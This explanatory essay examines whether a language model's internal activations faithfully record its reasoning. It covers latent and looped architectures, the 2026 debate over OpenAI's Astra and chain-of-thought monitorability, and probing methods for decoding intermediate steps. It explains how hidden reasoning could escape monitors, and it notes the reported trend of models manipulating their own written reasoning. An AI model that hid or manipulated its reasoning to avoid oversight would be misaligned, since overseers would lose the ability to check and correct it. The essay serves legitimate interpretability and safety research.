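# When an AI's Internal State Counts as a Faithful Record of Its Reasoning

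## Reasoning that leaves no text

A large language model produces text one piece at a time, and it carries out a long numerical computation between pieces. Since about 2024, developers have trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the people who supervise the models have come to rely on reading those steps. But part of the reasoning never becomes text. It exists only as vectors of numbers inside the network, and anyone who wants to know the steps has to recover them from those vectors. Researchers sometimes call such a vector a faithful record of the reasoning, but they mean several different things by this, and a vector can be faithful in one sense without being faithful in the others.

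### Tokens, layers and activations

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word, part of a word, digit or punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a vector (its embedding) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and then a feedforward step works on each position separately.

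An activation, or internal state, is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and position while processing an input. Write h(t, ℓ) for the activation at position t after layer ℓ. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds an update to it:

h(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ − 1) + u(t, ℓ)

Layer ℓ computes the update u(t, ℓ) from the previous layer's activations at position t and all earlier positions. Each layer adds its update to a running sum called the residual stream, so layer 20 can still use what layer 5 contributed unless a layer in between has cancelled it. After the last layer, L, the network converts the sum h(t, L) into a score for every token in the vocabulary, selects a token, appends it to the text and starts again at the first layer. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

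A small addition problem shows where reasoning can take place. The problem is to add three digits, a, b and c. Adding the first two gives an intermediate sum, m = a + b, and adding the third gives the answer, y = m + c. With 3, 4 and 2, m is 7 and y is 9.

A model that reasons in writing produces a chain of thought, such as "3 + 4 = 7, 7 + 2 = 9". The 7 is a token in the text, so a person can read it and the model can use it to compute the second sum. *Reasoning Beyond Language*, a survey by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), contrasts this with latent chain of thought, in which each step is a dense vector or a transformation of the model's activations.

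Even a model that writes everything down also passes information forward through attention, which lets later positions use earlier activations directly. As the equation above shows, layer ℓ can use only what layer ℓ − 1 has produced, at whatever position, so every transfer through attention also moves information up one layer. If a chain of dependent steps needs more than the model's L layers, the model has to output a token and feed it back in at the first layer to continue. The model's depth therefore limits how much consecutive reasoning it can do without producing text.

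### Where the text drops out

The most ordinary case is a model that answers immediately. Asked to add 3, 4 and 2 and print only the result, it prints 9. If it computed the intermediate sum 7, it did so somewhere in the middle layers of a single forward pass. Every transformer can do this without being designed to. How much reasoning fits into one pass depends on the network's depth and on how well training has taught the network to use it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the amount is growing, and wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that with better pretraining, models "become much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all".

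Latent reasoning models remove the text deliberately. In ordinary generation, the step from one position to the next squeezes the final activation down to a single token w, and the next position starts from that token's embedding:

h(t + 1, 0) = E(w), with w selected from the scores that h(t, L) yields

Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, leaves out the selection of a token and uses the final activation itself as the next input:

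h(t + 1, 0) = h(t, L)

CODI, short for Continuous Chain-of-Thought via Self-Distillation, does nearly the same but sends the vector through a small projection network P first, to bring an output of the stack into better alignment with what the bottom of the stack normally receives:

h(t + 1, 0) = P(h(t, L))

A vector fed back in this way is called a latent thought. After k latent thoughts, the model returns to tokens and prints its answer. The limit of L layers no longer holds, because k + 1 forward passes now run in sequence with no token in between, allowing a chain of up to (k + 1) × L layers. A 22-layer model with six latent thoughts could run through 154 layers before printing a token.

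Reasoning in vectors is attractive partly because it saves computation. Many tokens in a written chain ("so", "the") are there only for grammar, yet each requires a full forward pass. A vector can also keep several possible continuations open, whereas a token commits the model to one. Chen and colleagues list these advantages. More relevant here, they also warn that without direct supervision the vectors may drift, and that it is unclear whether a model is reasoning through them or exploiting correlations between questions and answers. Coconut's training loss applies only to the text the model eventually prints, and useful vectors are supposed to form as a by-product, so nothing in training requires the first latent thought in the arithmetic problem to hold the 7. CODI's training adds a teacher that reasons in writing and pulls the student's activation at certain ordinary tokens towards the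 teacher's, but this still gives the latent thoughts themselves no target. Other methods do supply one. SIM-CoT, for example, trains an auxiliary decoder to turn each vector back into the written step it represents. Later experiments test directly whether Coconut and CODI reason through their vectors.

Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, add computation by increasing depth. They run each position through the same layers several times before producing a token, without passing anything extra from one position to the next. If B is the shared stack of layers and s(r) is the state at one position after r loops, then s(r) = B(s(r − 1)) for r = 1 up to the number of loops R, and the total depth is R times that of the stack.

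Raschka (2026) gives several examples of looped models in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model with public weights, runs through its 22 layers twice, so step 23 of the computation reuses the weights of layer 1, step 24 those of layer 2, and so on to step 44. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs through its 48 layers four times, for 192 steps. A looped model uses less memory than a conventional network of the same depth, because it stores only one set of weights for the repeated layers, but it uses no less computation.

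The recurrent-depth model of Jonas Geiping and colleagues, from 2025, has a more elaborate layout. Two initial layers process the input, four shared layers loop, and two final layers produce the output. On every loop, the shared layers receive both the output of the initial layers and their own previous state, so the input remains available however many loops the model runs. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training, and users can set the finished model to 8, 32 or 64 loops, which amounts to 36, 132 or 260 layers per token. Performance on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, levels off after about eight loops, while performance on grade-school mathematics and programming problems keeps improving beyond that.

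Raschka points out that a looped model can still write a chain of thought. The loops add computation before each token but don't replace the tokens. In the arithmetic problem, the model might compute the 7 on the first loop and the 9 on the second, then print only the 9, or it might print both numbers.

### The dispute over Astra

Until the autumn of 2026, most of this concerned small research models. On 1 September, *The Information*, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, its forthcoming frontier model. The article relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), an essay published the next day, the article likened the design to that of Geiping and colleagues. The article also said that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the written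 reasoning legible.

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". "Neuralese" is the nickname for machine reasoning in a form that humans cannot reliably understand. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

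Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He blamed "confused reporting" for the alarm. He added that monitoring the chain of thought was fragile and getting harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

This statement is consistent with Astra looping, as Hashim noticed, but in Raschka's view it fits a conventional network with twice as many layers just as well. It also gives only a ratio to a number that OpenAI withheld when it released GPT-4 in 2023. If we accept it, though, Astra can't carry on long trains of thought in its loops, because anything that takes more than about two GPT-4 passes in a row must still go through a token. The essay on Astra's architecture also cites the argument that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run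 once. This seems right, since depth limits the number of unwritten steps whether or not the layers are looped.

The reasoning behind that comparison is sound as far as it goes, because depth limits how many steps a network can take without writing them down, and both networks have a depth of 64.

Critics replied that depth in a looped model is an adjustable setting, which Greenblatt called a "dial". He wrote that Pachocki's statement is consistent with a model that now runs at a low loop count but could run at a much higher one after trivial changes, perhaps a little fine-tuning. A conventional network can't be deepened this way, because adding layers means training a larger model. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) reports that several other experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying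 the technique and extending it until the reasoning became completely opaque.

How much the adjustable number of loops matters depends on whether more loops improve results, and the public evidence is mixed. Nanbeige's developers settled on two loops because a third brought small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. Geiping's model kept improving at mathematics with many more loops, but it has only 3.5 billion parameters, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how looping affects a model of Astra's size.

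A factor of two may also not be small, because it refers to the number of layers, and the amount of reasoning that fits into them need not grow in proportion. The essay on Astra cites experiments in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task that a model could complete without writing anything down. At that rate, twice the layers would multiply the length by about six. The essay adds two major caveats, that the experiments had several confounders and that extra loops presumably help less than extra layers.

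OpenAI has since said more about the trend than about the architecture. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki described the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring as "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes, none of them looping: reasoning is increasingly mixed with communication and tool use that developers must supervise, models are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they are becoming more capable without any written reasoning. Astra's system card, the safety document released with it, reported somewhat less monitorable reasoning than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and linked this mostly to shorter and less informative traces. Raschka comments that this does not establish looping as the cause.

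*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 10 November 2026) reported that "some architectural changes" improve reasoning without a chain of thought. So does lower perplexity, which means that the model predicts text better before any further training. The finding about architecture is in slight tension with Pachocki's September remark, but the two are compatible because a design change can worsen a trend that has other causes. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as only "reportedly" a looped transformer.

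The result about perplexity may be the more important one. Developers routinely lower perplexity, so the share of reasoning that fits inside a forward pass will probably grow even if no one builds deeper loops. That would increase the need to examine activations.

### Three tests under one name

Suppose a model of any of these designs is asked to add 3, 4 and 2 and prints 9 without writing any steps. The answer alone does not show whether the network ever computed 7. It could have added 4 and 2 first and then 3, or memorised the answers to all thousand combinations of three digits. A researcher therefore looks at an activation, finds what seems to be a 7, and calls the state a faithful record of the intermediate sum. That conclusion can rest on any of three tests.

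A state has decodable content if a decoder can recover the 7 from it better than suitable controls can. A decoder is any procedure that turns an activation into a statement about its content. The answer causally depends on the state if the model no longer prints 9 once the researcher removes the state, or the 7 in it. Counterfactual sensitivity is the most demanding criterion. It requires that the state change from 7 to 8 when the first digit changes from 3 to 4, and that the model print 10 when the researcher puts an 8 into the state and leaves the digits alone.

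## What "faithful record" claims

Suppose a researcher finds the 7 with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. If the researcher then calls the activation a faithful record of the reasoning, that makes three claims: that the activation holds 7 as the sum of the first two digits, that the model used this 7 to reach 9, and that the probe's output matches what the activation holds.

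Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A model that has memorised all the answers might also compute the 7 but never use it. A probe might output 7 when the model has wrongly stored 8, because the activation also contains the digits 3 and 4 and the probe has learned to add them. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) draws similar distinctions for a model that chooses a route through a maze described in its prompt. A decoder may recover the route the model did not take, but because the prompt contains every route, this does not show that the model worked out the alternative or that the alternative influenced the choice.

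### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers first used "faithful" to describe explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that many of their colleagues confused it with "plausible". An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Some systems of the time had a second component that justified each decision. Developers trained it on justifications written by people, so it learned to write what a person would have written, regardless of how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

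They also warn against measuring faithfulness by whether explanations help people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would tend to trust the model when it was right and make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

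Their rule is that tests of an explanation's faithfulness should use neither human opinion of the explanation nor the correct answers to the task. The same rule applies to activations. A reading of 7 in the middle layers looks right because most people would add 3, 4 and 2 in that order. But if the model added the 4 and the 2 first, its intermediate sum was 6, and the reading of 7 is plausible but false.

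Jacovi and Goldberg also want to drop yes-or-no verdicts. Any explanation simplifies the process it explains, so a critic who looks long enough will find inputs where the two differ. It is more useful to know how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. For example, a probe for the intermediate sum might be reliable for sums below ten but not when the model has to carry.

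They also warn that the claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs testing like any other. Researchers had treated attention weights, which show how much each position draws on the others, as self-explanatory until later experiments cast doubt on this.

### Is a latent state faithful by definition?

Latent states invite the same kind of claim. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Ouro models, call a thinking process faithful if it is procedurally correct and causally coupled to the final answer. By causal coupling they mean that if someone altered an intermediate step, the answer would change accordingly. In a looped model, they continue, the latent states are themselves the causal path to the answer, and any text decoded from them is an "instrumented readout". Pushed slightly further than they take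 it, this becomes an argument that a latent state cannot be unfaithful at all:

1. A record of reasoning is unfaithful only if it departs from the process that produced the answer.
2. In a latent reasoning model, the latent states produced the answer.
3. So the latent states are the process.
4. Nothing departs from itself.
5. So the latent states cannot be unfaithful.

Treating a model's internal state as the record of its reasoning is appealing because the network produces a written chain of thought in addition to its internal computation, and the two may not match. If the model writes nothing, there is no text that could differ from the computation.

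Premise 2 is more certain for some designs than for others. In Ouro, everything that leads to the answer passes through the loops, so the premise is true of all the states taken together. In Coconut, the positions that produce the answer can also attend directly to the question, so the answer may bypass the latent thoughts. Only an experiment can show whether it does. Even in Ouro, the premise may not be true of a particular part of a state, such as the part that holds the 7, because the later layers may ignore that part.

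The phrase "procedurally correct" is also awkward. If it means that the model reasons well, it doesn't belong in a definition of faithfulness. A model that adds 3 and 4, gets 8 and prints 10 has reasoned badly, but "8, then 10" is still an accurate record of its steps. If the phrase means that the record describes the procedure correctly, it can't apply to a vector until someone decodes the vector into a description.

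The main objection to the whole argument is that only a statement can be accurate or inaccurate. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) makes the underlying point that a single message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. Suppose the third digit is always 2 in the researcher's data, so the final answer is always 2 more than the intermediate sum. One decoder outputs 7 and labels it the intermediate sum, while another outputs 9 from the same activation and labels it the final answer. They can both be right on every example, and nothing in the activation favours either of them. On this view, faithfulness is a property of an activation and a decoder together. Premise 4 is true, but only because nothing can depart from itself. That is also true of a chess game, and it doesn't make the game an accurate record of itself.

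The objection seems right, but part of the argument still holds. The latent states have no further process behind them to misrepresent. Reasoning in vectors removes the gap between what a model writes and what it computes, but not the gap between what it computes and what a person can read.

Zhu and colleagues reply that the projection of each state into words is a faithful snapshot of what the model currently represents, because the training loss applies directly to the output of every loop. However, the loss trains every loop towards the same target, the next token of the text. In the addition problem, that target is 9 on both the first loop and the fourth. An early readout is therefore a provisional answer, and nothing in the training pushes it towards 7. It could accurately show the model's current best guess and still leave out the step that led to it.

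The Ouro researchers did not test their own counterfactual criterion because they considered it impossible to manipulate the latent process in their model, although other researchers routinely overwrite activations. Instead, they checked whether the answer changes from loop to loop. The smaller Ouro model judged whether two Quora questions meant the same thing, for 1,000 pairs. Its answers after the second loop matched those after the third on 551 pairs and those after the fourth on only 361. A linear probe on the state at the end of one loop also failed to predict the next loop's answer reliably. The researchers conclude that the model really is updating its decision as it loops.

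The probe result supports this. The agreement figures are harder to interpret because the questions have only two possible answers. A model that leaned towards "yes" after the second loop and "no" after the fourth could change its answer this often regardless of the questions. In any case, a changed answer shows that the later loops had an effect, but not what content they used or how the answer would change if that content were different.

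### Conditions for representation

If faithfulness depends partly on the decoder, some decoders must be ruled out, because a powerful one can compute things that the model never computed. Philosophers have proposed conditions for saying that a state represents something, and these limit which decoders are acceptable.

Harding proposes three criteria for whether a system's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property across the inputs of a task, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property. She presents these criteria as building blocks for different theories of representation and expects experiments to satisfy them to varying degrees.

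For the condition about use, Harding requires the output to degrade in the way one would expect from losing the particular property, because damaging an activation can make a model worse for many reasons. Suppose a model is about to choose a verb after "the man with the children", and a researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular. If the model was using that information, it should now have trouble choosing between "is" and "are". If it switches to "was" instead, its performance has also dropped, but this is no evidence that it was using information about number.

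In her example of misrepresentation, the language model BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because its activation encodes "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would alter the activation until part-of-speech probes output "noun", while changing as little else as possible, and see whether BERT becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. If it does, the original activation misrepresented the word.

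Harding's account partly answers an objection to the view that only readings of an activation can be true or false. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that a genuine representation should be able to be wrong "by its own lights", without an outside interpreter to judge it. In Harding's account, the later layers replace that interpreter. An activation is wrong if the later layers respond to it as they would to a noun when the word is a verb, or to an 8 when the sum is 7.

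An error can be in the model's computation or in the probe's reading of it, and it matters which one a test detects. If the model has computed 8 for 3 + 4 and the probe outputs 8, the model is wrong but the reading is faithful. If the probe outputs 7, it gives the correct sum but misreports what the model computed. Researchers usually train probes on correct labels, so training rewards the second probe and penalises the first. The two probes are indistinguishable on problems the model gets right, because both output the correct answer.

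Some researchers do not think misrepresentation needs its own condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider it redundant for their purposes, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can obviously mark one wrongly.

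They are looking for that kind of marking. They ask when a model has something like beliefs, meaning an internal distinction between true and false sentences that helps determine its output. They assess a candidate state together with its decoder against four requirements, which the pair can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the decoded values are mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. This is a weak requirement by itself, because only uncontroversial facts can serve as test material. Many other properties coincide with truth on such facts, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, the two philosophers re-examined probes that other researchers had trained to detect truth. The probes scored over 80 per cent on a set of common facts, but only between 40 and 60 per cent when the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the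 capital of France".

Coherence is meant to catch such failures. If a decoder gives a sentence a high value, it should give the negation a low one, and rephrasing the sentence should make no difference. But a decoder that tracks what most Westerners believe would also be fairly coherent. Uniformity requires the same decoder to work across subjects, so that researchers can use it where nobody knows the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is there for the investigator's benefit. They also acknowledge some weak evidence against it, since the direction that separates true from false can differ between plain and negated sentences about cities. Use is much the same requirement as in Harding. If a researcher pushes a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should start to recommend something else for the rain.

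For the addition problem, these requirements would mean that the decoder finds the right sum, finds the same sum for 4 + 3 as for 3 + 4, still works when the digits are written as words, and picks out something that the later layers use. If a state met them all, there would be good reason to think it holds the 7. But the requirements apply to a model at one moment, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how its beliefs at different moments should relate, which is the most important question for a record of reasoning.

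### Having a reason and acting on it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines the basing relation as the one that holds between a reason and a belief when someone holds the belief for that reason. People often have a good reason for a belief but hold it for a different, bad one. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer imagined a demon that systematically does this to us, leaving our beliefs true and our reasons adequate but making each belief rest on the wrong reason. The model that computes the 7 and then looks up the 9 is similar, because all its values are correct but its answer does not rest on the intermediate sum.

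According to most accounts, a belief rests on a reason only if the reason caused it, but many causes of beliefs are not reasons. In an example of Alvin Plantinga's, someone is so rattled by seeing Sylvia that they drop a cup of tea, scald their leg and come to believe that it hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause that belief but is not evidence for it. *Epistemic Reasons II* gives a starker case, a brain lesion that makes beliefs pop into someone's head. A network also contains many states that help cause its answer without being reasons for it. For example, a state that only keeps the signal within the range that later layers can handle might be necessary for printing 9 without being a step in the addition. The test of causal necessity, which removes a state and checks whether the answer fails, can therefore pick out a state that is not a reason.

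Kevin McCain tried to exclude such cases by counting only direct causes, defined by what would happen if someone intervened on them. He also requires the reasons to be enough to maintain the belief when all its other direct causes are switched off, which is close to what interpretability researchers call causal sufficiency. Oddly, if Sally infers q from p and then t from q, his account implies that her belief in t does not rest on p, because p is not a direct cause. In the addition problem, the 9 would rest on the 7 and the 2, and would only "depend" on the 3 and the 4. Recording only direct causes is reasonable, provided that the record includes every link in the chain.

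Marshall Swain's counterfactual account also counts a reason that would have caused the belief if the actual cause had been missing. It was inspired by the case of a superstitious lawyer who has found a sound but complicated proof that a client is innocent, but can believe it only because the cards say so. Swain holds that the lawyer's belief rests on the proof as well. By the same standard, if a model has memorised the answer but would use its 7 if a researcher disabled the memory, its original answer rested on the 7. This seems wrong for oversight. A supervisor may well want to know about the fallback, but a record of what the model did on this occasion should leave it out.

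Joseph Tolliver's objection to Swain also applies here. A physics student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period. Either quantity can be calculated from the other, so her belief about the period would have supported her belief about the length if she had held both without the measurement. Swain's account therefore wrongly implies that she based her belief about the length on her belief about the period. The intermediate sum m and the answer y are related in the same way, because y = m + c and m = y − c.

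Some accounts of what it means to base a belief on a reason don't rely on causes, or not on causes alone. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists one that depends on whether the reason seems good to the person, and another that depends on what people would say if asked to defend the belief. Applying the second account to a language model amounts to requesting an explanation and trusting it, which brings back the earlier problem that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

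A record of reasoning needs only the structure of the basing relation, that is, which contents produced which others. The model doesn't have to believe anything, so such a record is possible even if basing itself doesn't apply to vectors. One might doubt that it does, since Dwayne Moore, in an abstract among PhilArchive's *Results for 'Epistemic basing'*, denies that even human beliefs can be based on brain processing.

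### What a record of reasoning has to contain

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes what a full record might look like. His proposed "thought logging" system would take the computational facts about an AI system as input and produce a running list of its goals, judgements and probabilities. His sample log for a chess program has four entries: the goal of winning, the judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

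Each of the first three entries combines a proposition with an attitude towards it. A list of active concepts would be much less informative, because "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model that represents an order to kill humans and in one that represents an order not to. The attitude matters too, because a forecast that something terrible will happen is very different from a plan to bring it about. A bare 7 is similarly ambiguous, since it could be the sum of two digits, a first guess at the answer, or a digit copied from elsewhere in the prompt. Chalmers describes a partial solution in which separate probes look for names and countries and another probe matches them, producing statements such as "Greg lives in Italy".

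No log can be complete, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active or significant. He also uses "attitude" so broadly that a thermostat has attitudes, which avoids the dispute about whether AI systems have minds.

The ideal version would include what he calls reason logging: a link from an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the earlier one played a substantial part in forming it. This is the basing relation, written down. To see what the links add, take three ways in which a model could arrive at the same values for 3, 4 and 2, with m for the intermediate sum and y for the answer:

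- a and b give m, then m and c give y (addition in two steps)
- a and b give m, while a, b and c together give y (a memorised answer and an idle sum)
- a, b and c give y, then y and c give m (a memorised answer, with the sum worked out backwards)

All three models contain 3, 4, 2, 7 and 9, and a perfectly accurate list of values would be identical for all of them.

If the 7 exists before the 9 does, the model can't have worked it out backwards from the 9. But the order of the steps can't distinguish the first model from the second, in which the 7 might come earlier simply because it takes less work. The order in which a decoder finds the values may also differ from the order in which the model computes them, since a decoder that first finds the 9 in layer 14 may have missed it in layer 12. When a decoder trained to find unchosen routes was right 52.1 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent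 for guessing, Sion was careful not to conclude that the model had no representation of those routes.

Only the counterfactual sensitivity test distinguishes the first two models. Changing the 7 to an 8 makes the model that adds in two steps print 10, but the other model still prints 9.

Chalmers reviews the existing methods and finds none that could keep such a log. Causal tracing, which restores individual activations in a corrupted run, handles one fact at a time, which the researcher has to choose in advance. Each probe needs its own training data with known answers. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a small number of active features, can find things nobody was looking for, but these are mostly concepts rather than whole propositions. Written chains of thought contain whole propositions, often with reasons, but they are frequently unfaithful and leave a lot out.

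Checking the links between entries would take the most work. In a log of 100 entries whose order is known, there are 4,950 pairs in which the earlier entry might have supported the later one. Testing one pair at a time would also miss any case in which either of two earlier entries was enough to support a later one, because the later entry would still appear if only one of them were removed.

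## Decodable content

To test whether an activation holds the 7, a researcher needs only a collection of activations and the correct sum for each. This makes decodable content the easiest of the three tests to run. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks. Interpreting a good score is much harder than running the test.

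### A probe and its accuracy

The simplest probe is linear. The sum of the first two digits can be anything from 0 to 18, and for each of these 19 values the probe computes a probability:

p = softmax(W h + v)

Here h is the activation, W is a matrix with one row of weights for each possible sum, and v is a list of 19 constants. W h + v gives each sum a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher runs the model on many problems, records h each time, and adjusts W and v, but not the model, until the probe gives the right sums high probabilities. The probe's accuracy is the share of new problems on which its most probable sum is correct. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), adds one or more layers between h and the scores.

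High accuracy seems to show that the model has worked out the sum. But even a linear probe can do this addition by itself. Suppose the model has only copied the first two digits into h, as two numbers a and b. The probe can then give each candidate sum s the score

2s(a + b) − s²

A linear probe can give each candidate sum s the score 2s(a + b) − s², because for any fixed s this is a weighted sum of a and b plus a constant. With 3 and 4, the scores for 6, 7 and 8 are 48, 49 and 48. The correct sum always scores highest, because the score equals (a + b)² − (a + b − s)², which is largest when s = a + b. The probe would be right on every problem even though the model had not added the numbers.

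### Why mutual information is too cheap

One way to make the test exact is to ask how much information the activation carries about the sum, regardless of any particular probe. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, propose that probing should estimate mutual information:

I(h; m) = Ent(m) − Ent(m | h)

Ent(m) is the entropy of the intermediate sum m, the uncertainty about it in bits before observing the activation h. Ent(m | h) is the uncertainty that remains after observing h. If the digits are random, Ent(m) is about 4.03 bits. If h fully determines m, Ent(m | h) is zero, so the mutual information between h and m is also about 4.03 bits.

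The trouble is that the prompt settles the sum too. A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that no function of x can carry more information about m than x itself does. Leaving aside the random choice of output tokens, a network is deterministic, so each activation is a function of the prompt x, and

I(h; m) ≤ I(x; m)

The digits 3, 4 and 2 therefore carry all 4.03 bits before the first layer runs. Later layers can lose some of this information but can't add to it. Pimentel and colleagues prove the stronger result that BERT's activations carry exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does, as long as no two sentences produce the same activations. This is a mild assumption for continuous vectors, and it means the activations determine the sentence. The researchers conclude that, by this measure, looking for grammar in the activations is "nonsensical".

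Mutual information doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in an enemy's code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from them. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that a unique serial number for each sentence would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's activations do.

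### Usable information

Xu and colleagues fix this by specifying who is reading. They choose a set V of permitted decoders, such as all linear probes, and define the remaining uncertainty by the best decoder in that set:

Ent_V(m | h) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(m | h) for any decoder f in V

I_V(h → m) = Ent_V(m) − Ent_V(m | h)

f(m | h) is the probability that the decoder gives to the true value after seeing the activation, and Ent_V(m) is the lowest average loss that a decoder in V can achieve without seeing it. V must include decoders that ignore the activation, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information, just as breaking a code makes encrypted messages useful.

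Suppose an activation separately stores the two digits being added, with ten slots per digit and a 1 in the slot for its value, and the question is whether the intermediate sum is odd. The digits determine the answer, so the mutual information between the activation and the answer is 1 bit. But a linear probe can only add up separate contributions from the two digits, and neither digit alone changes the probability that the sum is odd, so the probe's usable information is 0. If a later layer computes the answer and writes it along a single direction of the activation, usable information rises to 1 bit, reflecting the network's computation, while mutual information stays the same.

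The measure doesn't help in this way for the sum, because a linear probe can already get all 4.03 bits from the copied digits. The definition of decodable content therefore requires both a specified class of decoders and a comparison with suitable controls.

### Memorising and effort

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the best-known control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They were studying whether ELMo, an early language model, encodes parts of speech, and worried that a probe might just memorise which words are nouns. So they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

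A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 on random tags, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the MLP was nearly as accurate on random tags. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on parts of speech by a tenth of a point.

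Control tasks rule out a probe that memorises answers, but not one that applies a general rule. In the addition problem, the control would give each pair of digits a random number as its "sum". A linear probe reading two copied digits could not learn these random sums, but it could add the digits. It would therefore have high selectivity even on an activation in which the model had not added them.

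Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort the probe needs. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, that Bob has only the activations, and that Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block of labels with no help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, Alice uses it to compress the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. The total length of the message is

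t log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations in block i + 1)

where t is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the activations make the labels easy to learn, the probe compresses well early on and the message is short. A second version of the method charges for the probe's weights directly, and it gave similar results.

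On ELMo's input layer, accuracy was higher for random tags than for real parts of speech, at 96.3 against 93.7 per cent. But the random tags had a description length (the amount of data needed to send them) of 302 kilobits, against 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. The random tags had higher accuracy in eight of them but a shorter description length in none. Measuring description length catches accuracy that a probe achieves only with a lot of data or a large network. A probe that learned to do addition itself would probably still pass, because addition is a simple rule that can be learned from a few examples.

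### What the input already gives away

A more direct check is to train a decoder that never sees the activations. Sion did this for the unchosen routes in the maze experiments. In the first experiment, a baseline given only the maze text and the model's choice scored 0.195 on 293 pairs, while the probe scored 0.020. A later analysis found another shortcut, reconstruction by elimination, in which a decoder that can identify the chosen route may be able to name the unchosen one even if the activation contains no trace of it.

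Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can mislead in the other direction. Imagine an activation that holds the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. A probe on this activation would do worse than one that sees just the word, since most words are not ambiguous, yet the activation contains exactly what the word leaves open. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the baseline to both probes. One sees the input embedding e, the other sees e and h together, and the difference estimates conditional usable information:

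I_V(h → m | e) = Ent_V(m | e) − Ent_V(m | e, h)

Conditional probing showed that RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, retains the part-of-speech information it adds from context into much deeper layers than earlier results had suggested. Only the information already available from the word itself fades in the later layers.

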